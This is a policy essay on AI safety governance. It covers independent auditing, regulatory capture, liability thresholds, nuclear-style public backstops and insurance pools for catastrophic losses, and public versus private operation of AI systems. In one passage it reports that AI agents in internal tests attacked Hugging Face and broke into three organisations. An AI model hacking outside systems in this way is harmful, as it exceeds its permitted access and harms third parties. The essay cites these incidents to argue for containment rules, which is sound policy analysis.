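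In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the crisis would cost more than $18 billion. It was a large company with valuable assets, a reputation to protect and a specialist regulator, yet it still put a dangerous aircraft into service. The case is therefore evidence against relying too heavily on liability, as well as against careless delegation.

Licensed AI inspectors would be more independent than Boeing's employees were. SB 813 requires them to be free of the developer's control, and Illinois bans any financial interest between an auditor and the developer beyond payment for the audit. But in both states the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor that loses one frontier developer as a client has very few others to turn to.

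*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others check some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI safety assessments are much harder to check than smoke readings, but the changes would cost little to copy.

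The threat of losing a licence also works only if the government is willing to revoke it. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, only four large firms remained to audit most of the world's biggest companies. If three inspectors covered every frontier developer, revoking one inspector's licence could leave some developers unable to operate legally. The government might tolerate poor work to avoid that.

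Finally, an inspector needs to examine the version of the system that will be in use. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and some FAA officials worked from outdated information about it. AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, so an annual audit in Illinois could be months out of date before its summary appears online.

Delegation can work. American airlines built an excellent safety record over decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees. It went badly wrong when the FAA could no longer challenge what those employees told it. A public body that licenses AI inspectors would need enough engineers of its own to repeat some of the inspectors' tests.

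### How regulators fail

Ignorance is a serious problem for public regulators too. The state laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to identify dangerous models because computing power is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and the Act requires annual advice on whether to update its definitions. Rules about auditors have a similar weakness. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's work.

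Regulators can also come to serve the industry they supervise. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Each firm has far more at stake in the details than any member of the public does. Hawley has objected to AI companies writing their own rules. A company that builds these systems may know which rules would work, so Anthropic's draft bill does not prove him right. But lawmakers should be most suspicious of clauses that help the company that wrote them, such as those that override stricter state laws.

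China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, but the FAA waited until 13 March. Having several regulators costs companies money, but one may act when another is too close to the manufacturer. This is a reason to let states enforce stricter AI laws, as Trahan's new version would.

Delay is a weakness of regulation in a fast-moving field. California passed AB 1405 in September 2026, but its ban on unregistered auditors starts in January 2029. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling every four months, agents could complete tasks 128 times as long by then. Lawsuits are often slow too, and they begin only after the harm. An inspector who can change tests, or a regulator that can suspend a model, could respond much faster than a legislature.

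Rules can also protect established companies from competition. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.03% of revenue for a developer that earns $65 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. The state laws largely avoid this by placing their heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But this exempts the smallest developers from those duties, and they are also the most likely to be unable to pay damages. Lawmakers could instead match the duties to the danger of the system and help small developers pay for testing.

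Officials also face distorted incentives, because regulation shifts decisions about safety to them without making them bear the residual losses. A regulator does not compensate the victims if it approves a dangerous system, or the people who would have benefited if it blocks a useful one. Newspapers report accidents far more often than they report treatments or products that never appeared, so officials may be too cautious. They may instead be too lenient if the regulated company is important to the government.

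### When liability alone is not enough

Whether a deployment needs a rule depends on how much harm a specific precaution would prevent and how much of that harm the firm expects to pay for. Let *H* be the expected harm the precaution would prevent each year, *k* its cost to the firm, *s* the share of the harm the firm expects to pay and *a* the yearly cost of writing and enforcing the rule. The firm will take the precaution voluntarily if *sH* is at least *k*. The rule is worth having if

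*sH* < *k* and *H* > *k* + *a*.

For example, a $30 million containment check might prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. If the developer expects to pay for 12% of the harm, the check saves it only $12 million, so it will refuse. A rule requiring the check that costs $5 million to enforce would leave society $65 million a year better off. If the developer expected to pay for 40%, the check would save it $40 million, and it would buy the check without a rule. If enforcement cost $80 million because the rule covered thousands of deployers, the rule would cost society more than it saved.

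Nobody will know *H* precisely, but a rough estimate may be enough to decide. At a 12% share, the same rule is worthwhile whether the check prevents $50 million or $200 million of harm a year. If the rule is worthwhile at some plausible values of *H* but not at others, the government could start with a cheaper rule that produces information, such as compulsory reporting of near misses.

Sometimes officials can tell that a system is dangerous but can't name a precaution that would make it safe. Rules can then limit where the system may operate, or let officials stop it until the developer shows that it has reduced the risk. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* defends SB 315 as a way to act before "a preventable catastrophe occurs". But the Act's audits and penalties give the state no direct power to stop a model's release, so the Act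 would prevent a catastrophe only if disclosure and modest penalties changed the developer's mind.

A rule that takes effect when a developer sells its model may start too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and to send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. For systems that can hack, containment rules should apply as soon as the system could reach a computer outside the company, even if it has no customers.

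## Design a public backstop for losses beyond private capacity

Safety rules can make a disaster less likely, but they don't cover the losses if one happens anyway. If the loss exceeds what the developer, its insurers and the rest of the industry can pay, the victims bear the remainder unless the government helps them. A public backstop sets in advance when the government will pay, how much, and what it gets in return.

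The main American model comes from nuclear power. As Trout notes, utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. AI developers can't buy nearly enough insurance either, but they have gone ahead without it, so a government backstop for them need not be as generous.

### Who pays after a nuclear accident

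The Price-Anderson Act makes a reactor's owner responsible for all nuclear damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025). In return, the Act caps what the industry owes for each accident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total (some accounts still give $13 billion). If that isn't enough, the owners pay a surcharge of up to 5%.

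A $50 billion accident would use up all of this money.

| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | A pool of private insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Industry call | Owners of 95 reactors, $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, about $7.9 million each | $0.75 billion |
| Remainder | Nobody, until Congress decides | $33.7 billion |

The government has promised very little for large reactors, although people often describe it as the top layer of the scheme. The Act commits Congress to consider further relief but does not specify where the money would come from. If Congress did nothing, victims would receive about 33 cents for every dollar they lost.

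They might also wait years for it. The Act limits the industry call to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the owners could take nearly seven years to pay in full. The site insurance could fall short too. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells it, sets a single $500 million limit for the lifetime of each site, so claims from one accident leave less for later ones.

Under the industry call, the owner that caused the accident would pay no more per reactor than any other owner. If it had one reactor, it would pay about $166 million of the $50 billion, or 0.3%, even if it had $10 billion in assets. This spreads the loss well, but it removes most of the incentive to prevent accidents that liability would have given a rich operator.

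### What Three Mile Island tested

The largest payout under the Act followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available and were ready to pay by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuees and asked them to return any unspent money, which some did. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. They paid about $71 million in total for claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

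The scheme has paid modest claims quickly, but no accident has ever triggered the industry call, so nobody knows how well it would raise $15 billion. *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the insurance rules for plants owned by limited liability companies. Such a company may have few assets apart from its reactor, and an AI pool would have the same problem if developers put their models in subsidiaries.

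The 2011 Fukushima disaster gives a better idea of the scale of a severe accident. Media reports put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion, and the Japanese government had to intervene. Three reactors released radiation at once. The Congressional Research Service calculates that for such an accident the American scheme would allow one call per reactor, for a total of $47.8 billion, and leave Congress to deal with the rest.

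### What the cap is worth

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that some American reactor causes the $50 billion accident. If the government promised to pay the $33.7 billion remainder, its expected payout would be $33.7 million a year, or about $355,000 per reactor. That would be a fair price for the promise before any allowance for risk or running costs. At a chance of 1 in 100 the price would be $337 million a year, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be $3.4 million.

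Published estimates of the subsidy vary about as widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor a year under the cap that Congress had adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes recalculated it in 1998 as $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000. For 95 reactors, these estimates total roughly $2.1 billion, $220 million and $57 million a year. They are in different years' dollars, but a larger difficulty is that severe accidents have been too rare for anyone to measure the odds.

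Private insurers may have judged those odds better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers had been more accurate. If the government had based its fee on its own study's estimate, it could have undercharged by a factor of 50.

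Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets, and Taxpayers for Common Sense (2021), a campaign group, lists it among nuclear power's "major legacy" subsidies. Supporters reply that it gives victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Both claims can be true. Taxpayers have paid little because no large accident has happened, but the cap can still be a considerable subsidy in years when nobody uses it.

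### Why reactor owners still take care

Insurers' surcharges give owners some reason to run their plants well. The insurance pool inspects each site and adds a surcharge to the premium based on what its engineers find. Trout reports that these surcharges broadly match the NRC's own assessments. But the average premium for a site with one reactor is only about $1.1 million a year, so even a large surcharge would be small compared with the cost of running the plant.

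Nuclear plant owners have more to fear from losing the plant, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and from each other. After Three Mile Island they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects members' plants and shares good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a utility did not heed the institute's warnings. The institute passed them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

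Sharing a bill may not be enough to make competitors supervise each other. Congress added the industry call in 1975, but Trout points out that owners did not create a mutual insurer or an effective inspection body until they had experienced a major accident and begun paying premiums in advance. The possibility of a future bill seems to have motivated them much less than annual premiums did.

### Four other public schemes

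The US terrorism insurance programme supports insurers, not the firms that buy cover. Congress created it after insurers withdrew from the market in 2001. Under the terms Congress renewed in 2019, commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover. Once the industry's losses from an attack exceed $200 million, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible equal to 20% of its relevant premiums from the previous year, within an overall limit of $100 billion a year. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1 billion in claims would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $800 million, or $360 million in total, and the government would pay the other $640 million.

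Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, but the government can later recover some of its payouts through a surcharge on commercial policies. Trout cites evidence that the programme has created more moral hazard among insurers than similar schemes in other rich countries have.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, by contrast, can pay for a clean-up straight away and then try to recover the money from the firm that caused the spill. The owner of a leaking ship or well is strictly liable up to a cap, but loses the protection of the cap if the spill resulted from gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules. Much of the fund's money comes from a tax on each barrel of oil. Careful and careless companies pay the same tax, but recovering money from the firm that caused the spill keeps most of the incentive to take care.

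Lawsuits were driving vaccine manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s, so Congress created the vaccine injury programme, which has its own fund and a special court. Injured people must go there first, and they don't have to show that anyone was at fault. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, at 75 cents for every disease the dose prevents. People who reject the court's decision can still sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they can't claim that the vaccine's design was defective. Pressure to make vaccines safe therefore comes mainly from regulators who test them before sale. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers similar no-fault compensation for harm caused by AI agents, because it would help victims quickly without a long dispute about blame.

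The US government covers a middle layer of losses to outsiders from commercial space launches. The Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest such loss that has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening, and the launch company must buy that much insurance, up to $500 million. If Congress approves the money, the government pays claims above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. The company is liable for anything beyond that. It pays no fee for the government's coverage, so safety depends on the conditions of its licence.

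| Scheme | Who pays, in order | What happens to care |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Site's insurers, all reactor owners, then Congress if it chooses | Weak through liability; stronger through inspection and licensing |
| Terrorism insurance | Insurers, then government and insurers together, with later surcharges | Insurers have less reason to price the risk |
| Oil spills | Spiller up to a cap; the fund pays what the spiller doesn't, then seeks repayment | Mostly preserved; careless firms lose the cap |
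| Vaccine injuries | Tax-financed fund, then the manufacturer in limited cases | Depends on approval before sale |
| Space launches | Launch company's insurers, government, then the company | Depends on the launch licence |

The oil fund is the best of these models for ordinary AI accidents where the responsible firm can be identified, because it pays victims quickly while keeping the firm liable. It is less useful when the firm has no money left, so an AI scheme would also need compulsory insurance or an industry pool.

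### Choices for the designer

The backstop needs a trigger. A dollar threshold is simple, but someone has to add up losses that may be spread across thousands of firms. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes about what counts as an "AI incident". An official could settle them by certifying the event, as the terrorism programme requires. But officials may hesitate. The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, although few people doubt it was terrorism.

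The choice of trigger also determines which losses the scheme covers. A scheme that only tops up court-awarded damages will not help a company like Hugging Face if the courts refuse to compensate its financial losses. Covering such losses directly would be fairer to these victims, but it could attract claims from every firm whose revenue fell during the crisis.

Private firms should pay first, and their share should be large enough to hurt them financially. That share can also grow over time. The terrorism programme's threshold rose from $5 million in 2002 to $200 million in 2019. Price-Anderson originally relied on a government indemnity, which Congress phased out in favour of the industry call. An AI backstop could start with a modest private layer and raise it as insurers gain experience. An expiry date would force Congress to review the terms, but only if it comes soon enough. In 2024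 Congress extended Price-Anderson's authority to cover new reactors until the end of 2065, and a similar extension would be far too long for AI.

A fee should depend on how dangerous the system is. Price-Anderson's old government indemnity charged each plant according to its maximum power output. Trout (2024) observes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this fee could have influenced how large a reactor the owner built, but not how carefully the owner ran it.

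If officials can't price risk well, they can attach safety conditions instead. A developer might have to accept inspections, report near misses and contain any model capable of hacking before the government agrees to cover its losses. The government can also punish carelessness after it has paid. It indemnifies contractors at the Energy Department's nuclear sites for up to $16.6 billion per accident, and it can fine them for breaking safety rules. But a non-profit contractor's fines can't exceed its contract's management fee, so they may not deter it much.

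Repayment by the firm at fault has similar effects to a fee. A developer that must repay the government from future profits has a reason to prevent the accident, provided the developer survives. A surcharge on the whole industry raises money more reliably, but it makes careful firms pay for a careless one.

Finally, Congress would have to decide whether victims can still sue. A no-fault fund would pay victims sooner, but lawsuits uncover evidence about what went wrong. Congress could combine the two by having the fund pay victims within weeks and take over their claims against the developer, as the oil fund does. The developer would then remain liable.

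### What people have proposed for AI

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* closely follows the nuclear model. Under its proposal, frontier developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The definition might refer to the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, or harm to critical infrastructure. Developers would have to insure this liability, which would be capped and exclusive, meaning that victims could sue only the developer.

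Trout's argument for the cap is reasonable, even though the cap seems to favor developers. A firm's assets already limit what it can pay. A cap well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make more money available to victims than unlimited liability does now. Trout also thinks that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would do little to improve precautions but would discourage some development. That seems plausible for precautions that prevent a catastrophe altogether. The argument is weaker for precautions like the emergency stop described earlier, which make a disaster smaller but no less likely.

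Exclusive liability is harder to defend when deployers control part of the risk. In the earlier example with two firms, the deployer spent nothing on care when the developer paid for everything. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, especially as systems become more autonomous. But a deployer that gives an AI agent access to a power grid can also do a lot to prevent an accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that an exclusive regime generally governs only whom victims can sue, so the developer could still recover money from a careless deployer. Lawmakers would need to stop developers from using standard indemnity clauses to pass the whole loss to small customers.

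For risks that no insurer will take, Trout's other 2024 paper proposes a compulsory government indemnity. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, and the fee would rise with the computing power used. The government would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts would estimate how likely they are in regular surveys.

Developers would take part in the survey and have a reason to understate the danger. To encourage honest answers, Trout proposes a payment rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an opinion and also predicts how others will answer. Suppose experts expect 20% of the group to say that a disaster has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance, but 35% actually say so. The people who gave that answer earn a bonus because it was more common than the group predicted. Under the rule's assumptions, an expert who expects most others to be honest does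 best by being honest too. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when it calculates that developer's fee.

The method rewards experts for honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong, as they were in the government's nuclear study. The fee also has some of the weakness that Trout found in the nuclear fee. If it depends only on computing power, developers will have a reason to train smaller models but not safer ones. The fee would also need to depend on the precautions each developer takes.

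Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. If contributors give a project *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, its total funding is

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

If four developers give $1 million each to a research project, it receives $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The difference makes sense because research that helps four developers is probably more valuable to the industry than research that helps one. But a developer could obtain public money by arranging for others to contribute in its place, so the government would have to police collusion.

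*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes an industry pool without a government layer. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay in full, the others would have to cover the rest. Riskier firms would pay more, according to a formula that might use computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman hopes that developers would then monitor each other, share safety tools and agree on common standards. He suggests exempting this cooperation from competition law.

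Suppose a developer causes $50 billion of harm and can pay $10 billion. Four competitors with risk shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would owe $16 billion, $12 billion, $8 billion and $4 billion of the remaining $40 billion. If they could pay, the victims would do far better than they would today. But these bills are far larger than the $166 million per reactor that nuclear operators can be charged under Price-Anderson, and one might bankrupt a second developer.

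Splitting the loss among the four competitors also weakens each one's incentive to monitor. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, preventing it would save them $40 million a year on average, but the largest would save only $16 million of that. If inspecting the dangerous developer cost $20 million, none of the four would do it alone, so they would have to agree to share the cost. A mutual insurer that inspects its members could solve this problem, and Friedman thinks developers might form one.

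To limit moral hazard, Friedman would have the pool pay only after the firm at fault had exhausted its own assets. This rule would encourage care much better than Price-Anderson's, under which the owner at fault pays the same as every other owner. Friedman would allow exceptions for a developer whose collapse might be dangerous, for instance because a less scrupulous rival could buy its models. That developer would have to repay the pool over time. The exception worries me because every developer in trouble would claim to qualify.

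*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) recommends covering losses without public money, through separate funds for different sectors financed by risk-based contributions from AI companies. It described a crisis large enough to drain such a fund as highly unlikely, though it allowed that this might change. The design still suits common accidents with limited losses, but the assumption about crises looks less safe after the incidents of 2026.

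*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes combining several of these ideas. Traditional insurers, investors in catastrophe bonds and a mutual owned by the developers would each carry part of the loss, and the government would cover the excess. In exchange, the government could demand better security, more disclosure and a contribution to its costs. No private insurer could carry out secret tests of whether models help people build weapons, but the government could give insurers summaries of the results. The report presents this as a preliminary sketch and doesn't specify how large each layer should be.

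*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares similar options for failures of widely used models. It concludes that a government backstop like the terrorism programme could absorb the largest losses but has the weakest political prospects in the near term, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act. That may be right, but a government that waits for a disaster will have to write the terms in a hurry.

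### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear reactors are in known places, and an accident at one does not usually make the others fail, so the other reactors' owners should still be able to pay when the industry is called on to contribute. An AI failure can hit many deployers and even several developers at once, so some members of an AI pool might need its money just when they are supposed to contribute. Customers could also abandon AI products from every developer after a disaster, which would cut the revenue meant to cover the losses.

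The small number of developers makes this worse. To raise as much as the nuclear industry call, five developers would have to pay $3 billion each. On paper, OpenAI and Anthropic could each cover that with less than three weeks' revenue at their 2026 rates, but a developer of Cohere's size could not. If small developers were exempt, the state might have to cover them directly. Price-Anderson already does this for reactors below 100 megawatts, which are exempt from the industry call. Their owners carry at most $74 million of compulsory insurance, and the government pays further damages up to a total of $560 million, a firmer commitment than it makes for larger operators.

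Reactors also change slowly enough for inspectors to keep up. But a developer can alter its AI model overnight, and a deployer can give the same model new powers without telling anyone. A fee that the government sets when training begins would not reflect either change. It would make more sense to review the fee at each major release and whenever the developer starts testing a dangerous ability such as hacking. Like safety rules, the scheme should cover internal tests as well as products on sale.

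The distinction between accidents and misuse is not clear-cut. Price-Anderson covers theft and sabotage as well as accidents. But reactor owners can put guards and fences around their fuel, while an AI developer sells access to its model to millions of strangers. The developer can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, and it should bear the loss if it neglects to do so. It can do much less once it has published a model for anyone to download, or if a foreign intelligence service steals one despite good security. The case for the government paying is stronger after such a theft, because defending companies against foreign states is partly the government's job. A developer that publishes a model chooses to give up control over later misuse, and the fee should reflect that.

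### Does a backstop subsidise danger?

A free backstop is a subsidy, and it encourages firms to do more of the activity it protects. But even without a formal scheme, firms may expect the government to help after a disaster, which weakens their incentive to guard against losses. Trout calls this "charity hazard". No government can convincingly say that it would leave the victims of a catastrophe without help, or let an industry fail if it considers that industry essential to the economy and national security. Governments increasingly see AI development this way, so AI developers already benefit from an unwritten promise of help without paying a fee or accepting any conditions.

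How a public backstop affects a developer's incentive to take care depends on whom the government rescues. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets could cause $50 billion of harm. If the government pays the $40 billion that the developer can't, the victims benefit, but the developer still loses everything it owns. Its incentive to take care is no weaker than before, because it was never going to pay that $40 billion. The incentive does weaken if the government also protects the developer's own $10 billion, for example through cheap loans or contracts that keep it in business.

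Suppose a precaution costs $15 million a year and halves the risk. It prevents $25 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Whether the developer takes it depends on the terms of the backstop.

| Arrangement | What the developer saves each year | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| No rescue | $5 million | No |
| It expects a rescue that saves half its assets | $2.5 million | No |
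| Formal backstop with a flat fee of $40 million | $5 million | No |
| Formal backstop with a fee equal to the expected cost to the state | $25 million | Yes |

Under the last arrangement, the precaution cuts the fee from $40 million to $20 million and the developer's own expected loss from $10 million to $5 million, so the developer faces the expected cost of the whole $50 billion loss even though it could never pay that much. A flat fee, like a flat insurance premium, may deter the developer from running the system at all, but it adds no incentive to take the precaution. With a flat fee, the government would have to require the precaution as a condition of cover.

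A formal backstop can therefore reduce an existing subsidy, but only if the fee is high enough or the conditions strict enough. It can also make matters worse. Developers can't be certain of an unwritten rescue. As Trout recognises, the more likely a frightened public is to demand that the government shut them down, the less they can count on a bailout. A law that guarantees payment removes some of this doubt. If politicians then keep the fee low to please the industry, developers will have a firmer promise than before at almost no cost.

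Trout takes the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as a hint that government rescues can be modest when the party clearly at fault has money. On a quick look at the evidence, the responsible companies relied on the government's emergency services but seem to have received very little subsidy in the end. A similar accident caused by one of the largest AI developers might not require a backstop at all. The case for a backstop is strongest for losses that even those developers could not pay but the government could.

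Some feared AI disasters would also exceed what a government could pay. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the health-related losses from COVID-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone, and no government could simply cover the losses from a pandemic several times worse. If a catastrophe destroyed the state, nobody could pay compensation, and there might be no survivors to receive it. A fee could still discourage developers from taking such a risk, but it would then be a tax on the risk rather than an insurance premium.

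## Decide whether the state should run the system itself

Under a public backstop, the state pays for losses while a private firm runs the system. Having the state run the system itself would only partly fit the ideal from the earlier tests, in which one party controls the risk and can pay for the whole loss. The state would have control and the most money, but it acts through officials, whose incentives differ from an owner's, and it can sometimes refuse to pay.

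### Contractors cut too much and officials try too little

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. The choice wouldn't matter if a contract could specify every aspect of the service, because the government could demand the same from a contractor as from its own staff. The paper models the aspects that the contract leaves out.

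A manager can look for two kinds of improvement. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c*(*e*), but lowers quality by an amount worth *b*(*e*) to the public. Effort *i* on raising quality produces a benefit of β(*i*), after subtracting what the improvement costs to run. A court can't verify any of this, so whoever owns the facility decides which ideas to adopt. Society does best if the manager maximises

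*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + β(*i*) − *e* − *i*.

A private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone, and it keeps the whole saving. To profit from better quality, it has to persuade the government to pay more, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises

*c*(*e*) + ½β(*i*) − *e* − *i*.

The damage to quality, *b*(*e*), has disappeared. A public manager needs permission for either kind of change, so the government can weigh the damage first. But the government can also replace the manager and keep part of the value of his ideas. If λ is the share it would lose by replacing him, he receives half of that share and maximises

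(λ/2)[*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + β(*i*)] − *e* − *i*.

A public manager takes the damage into account but has little reason to look for improvements of any kind. In the model, private provision always costs less than public provision, but its quality can be higher or lower.

Suppose a government wants an AI system to process benefit claims. A manager who spends *x* million dollars looking for savings saves 4√*x* million, and the same formula applies to spending on quality. If λ is one half, a public manager keeps a quarter of the value of his ideas. The contractor spends $4 million to save $8 million, regardless of how much hidden damage this does. The table shows the total gain to everyone, in millions of dollars a year.

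| Hidden damage per dollar saved | Value of quality ideas | Private contractor | Public manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | Ordinary | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 75 cents | Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 75 cents | Doubled | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| $3 | Doubled | −8.0 | 7.0 |

With ordinary quality ideas, the public manager becomes the better choice once each dollar saved does more than about 63 cents of damage. If quality ideas are worth twice as much, the contractor is again the better choice at 75 cents. Hart and colleagues assume that the damage never exceeds the saving, which rules out the bottom row. That row could be the important one for AI, because a developer that saves $1 million by skipping a test might cause a loss many times larger.

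Under this model, whether the state should run an AI system therefore depends on the job. Unseen cuts in quality can be dangerous, which favours the state, but better methods are also extremely valuable, and some make systems safer, which favours private firms. Hart and colleagues favour private rubbish collection, where lower quality does little harm, and private weapons manufacture, where innovation matters and a buyer can write performance requirements such as range into the contract. A buyer can also specify an AI system's speed and accuracy on known tasks, but not its behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

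Customers who can judge quality and switch suppliers can keep a contractor careful, but a person whose benefit claim goes through a government's AI system cannot switch to another one.

All this assumes that officials want what is best for the public. A corrupt politician will prefer a contractor, because a firm will pay a bribe to win a valuable contract. In the model, the firm would pay up to half the total gain, while a public manager would pay nothing for a job he could lose the next day. Politicians who practise patronage will instead keep too many services in-house, so that they can reward supporters with public jobs. Corruption seems the greater worry with AI, because the contracts can be huge, few officials can tell whether the price is fair, and an AI system creates relatively few jobs to hand out.

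### What happened in private prisons

Hart and colleagues thought the case for public operation applied to prisons. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper, mainly because they paid guards less. An American accreditation body had 463 standards for prisons, some covering details such as the calories in meals, but its rule on physical force required little more than that guards use it only when justified.

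Evidence on private prisons was limited at the time. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries, compared with 21 and 51 at two public prisons, although differences in reporting may explain some of the gap. At a private detention centre in New Jersey, the company had hired former warehouse guards. When a riot began in 1995, they ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The company had broken the training terms of its contract, and the government had not done all it could to enforce them.

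Better evidence came from Mississippi, where private prisons opened, expanded and closed at different times between 1996 and 2004. *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee, 2021) used these changes to compare prisoners whose chances of going to a private prison differed for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Those in private prisons served about 90 extra days, which cancelled half the savings from private contracting. The estimated effect on reoffending was too uncertain to show whether private prisons raised or lowered it.

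The state paid these companies a daily rate for each occupied bed. A public parole board decided when to release prisoners from both public and private prisons, but it considered their conduct. Private prisons cited 46% of their prisoners for breaking rules, compared with 18% in public prisons, before adjusting for differences between the prisoners. The state could have written a better payment rule, so this isn't purely a case where no contract could have covered quality.

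The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Monitoring of Contract Prisons* (2016) compared 14 private federal prisons with 14 public ones. The private prisons had more incidents per prisoner in six of eight categories, and their guards confiscated eight times as many illicit phones. The private prisons also had fewer positive drug tests and fewer cases of sexual misconduct. GEO Group, which ran some of them, objected that the public prisons held mostly US citizens, unlike its own. GEO has an interest in the result, but the inspectors acknowledged that they couldn't account for every difference in populations and locations.

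They also described a case in which the government itself had tried to save money on staff. The federal prison service set no minimum number of staff for the first two years of a contract in Reeves County, Texas, and added one after a riot.

Brazil combined private and state management in some prisons. A company did most of the work under a state-appointed warden and received a fixed fee however many prisoners it held. Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo found in *Private Operation with Public Supervision* that these prisons cost less than fully public ones and that their quality was similar or better.

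The arrangement relies on a warden who won't take bribes. If keeping the job is worth $500,000 to him and he has a 20% chance of being caught, taking a bribe would lose him $100,000 on average, so on financial grounds alone he would refuse any smaller bribe. An AI developer that could save $50 million by cutting its testing could offer an inspector much more than that. A state that copied Brazil's model for AI would need several inspectors on each site, so that a developer would have to bribe all of them.

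### Jobs that require probity

Some public jobs depend on more than cost and quality. *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (Williamson, 1999) examines foreign affairs, where a government needs officials to carry out their work with "loyalty and rectitude", which Williamson calls probity. A diplomat who exaggerates a threat to earn a bonus could do damage that a refund would not repair.

Williamson argued that only a public bureau could secure probity, through weak financial incentives, strict procedures and stable employment. He thought its extra running costs mattered little. Weak incentives are a defect of public employment in Hart and colleagues' model, but they are useful here because an official who gains nothing from a particular answer has less reason to distort it. Job security protects officials who give unwelcome advice, but it also protects incompetent ones, so the argument is best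 limited to jobs where a dishonest answer would be much worse than a slow one.

### Testing models

Public testers are better placed than private inspectors to tell a government whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. They can use secrets about weapons and foreign hackers that a government wouldn't share with a private inspector, and they don't lose a client when a model fails a test.

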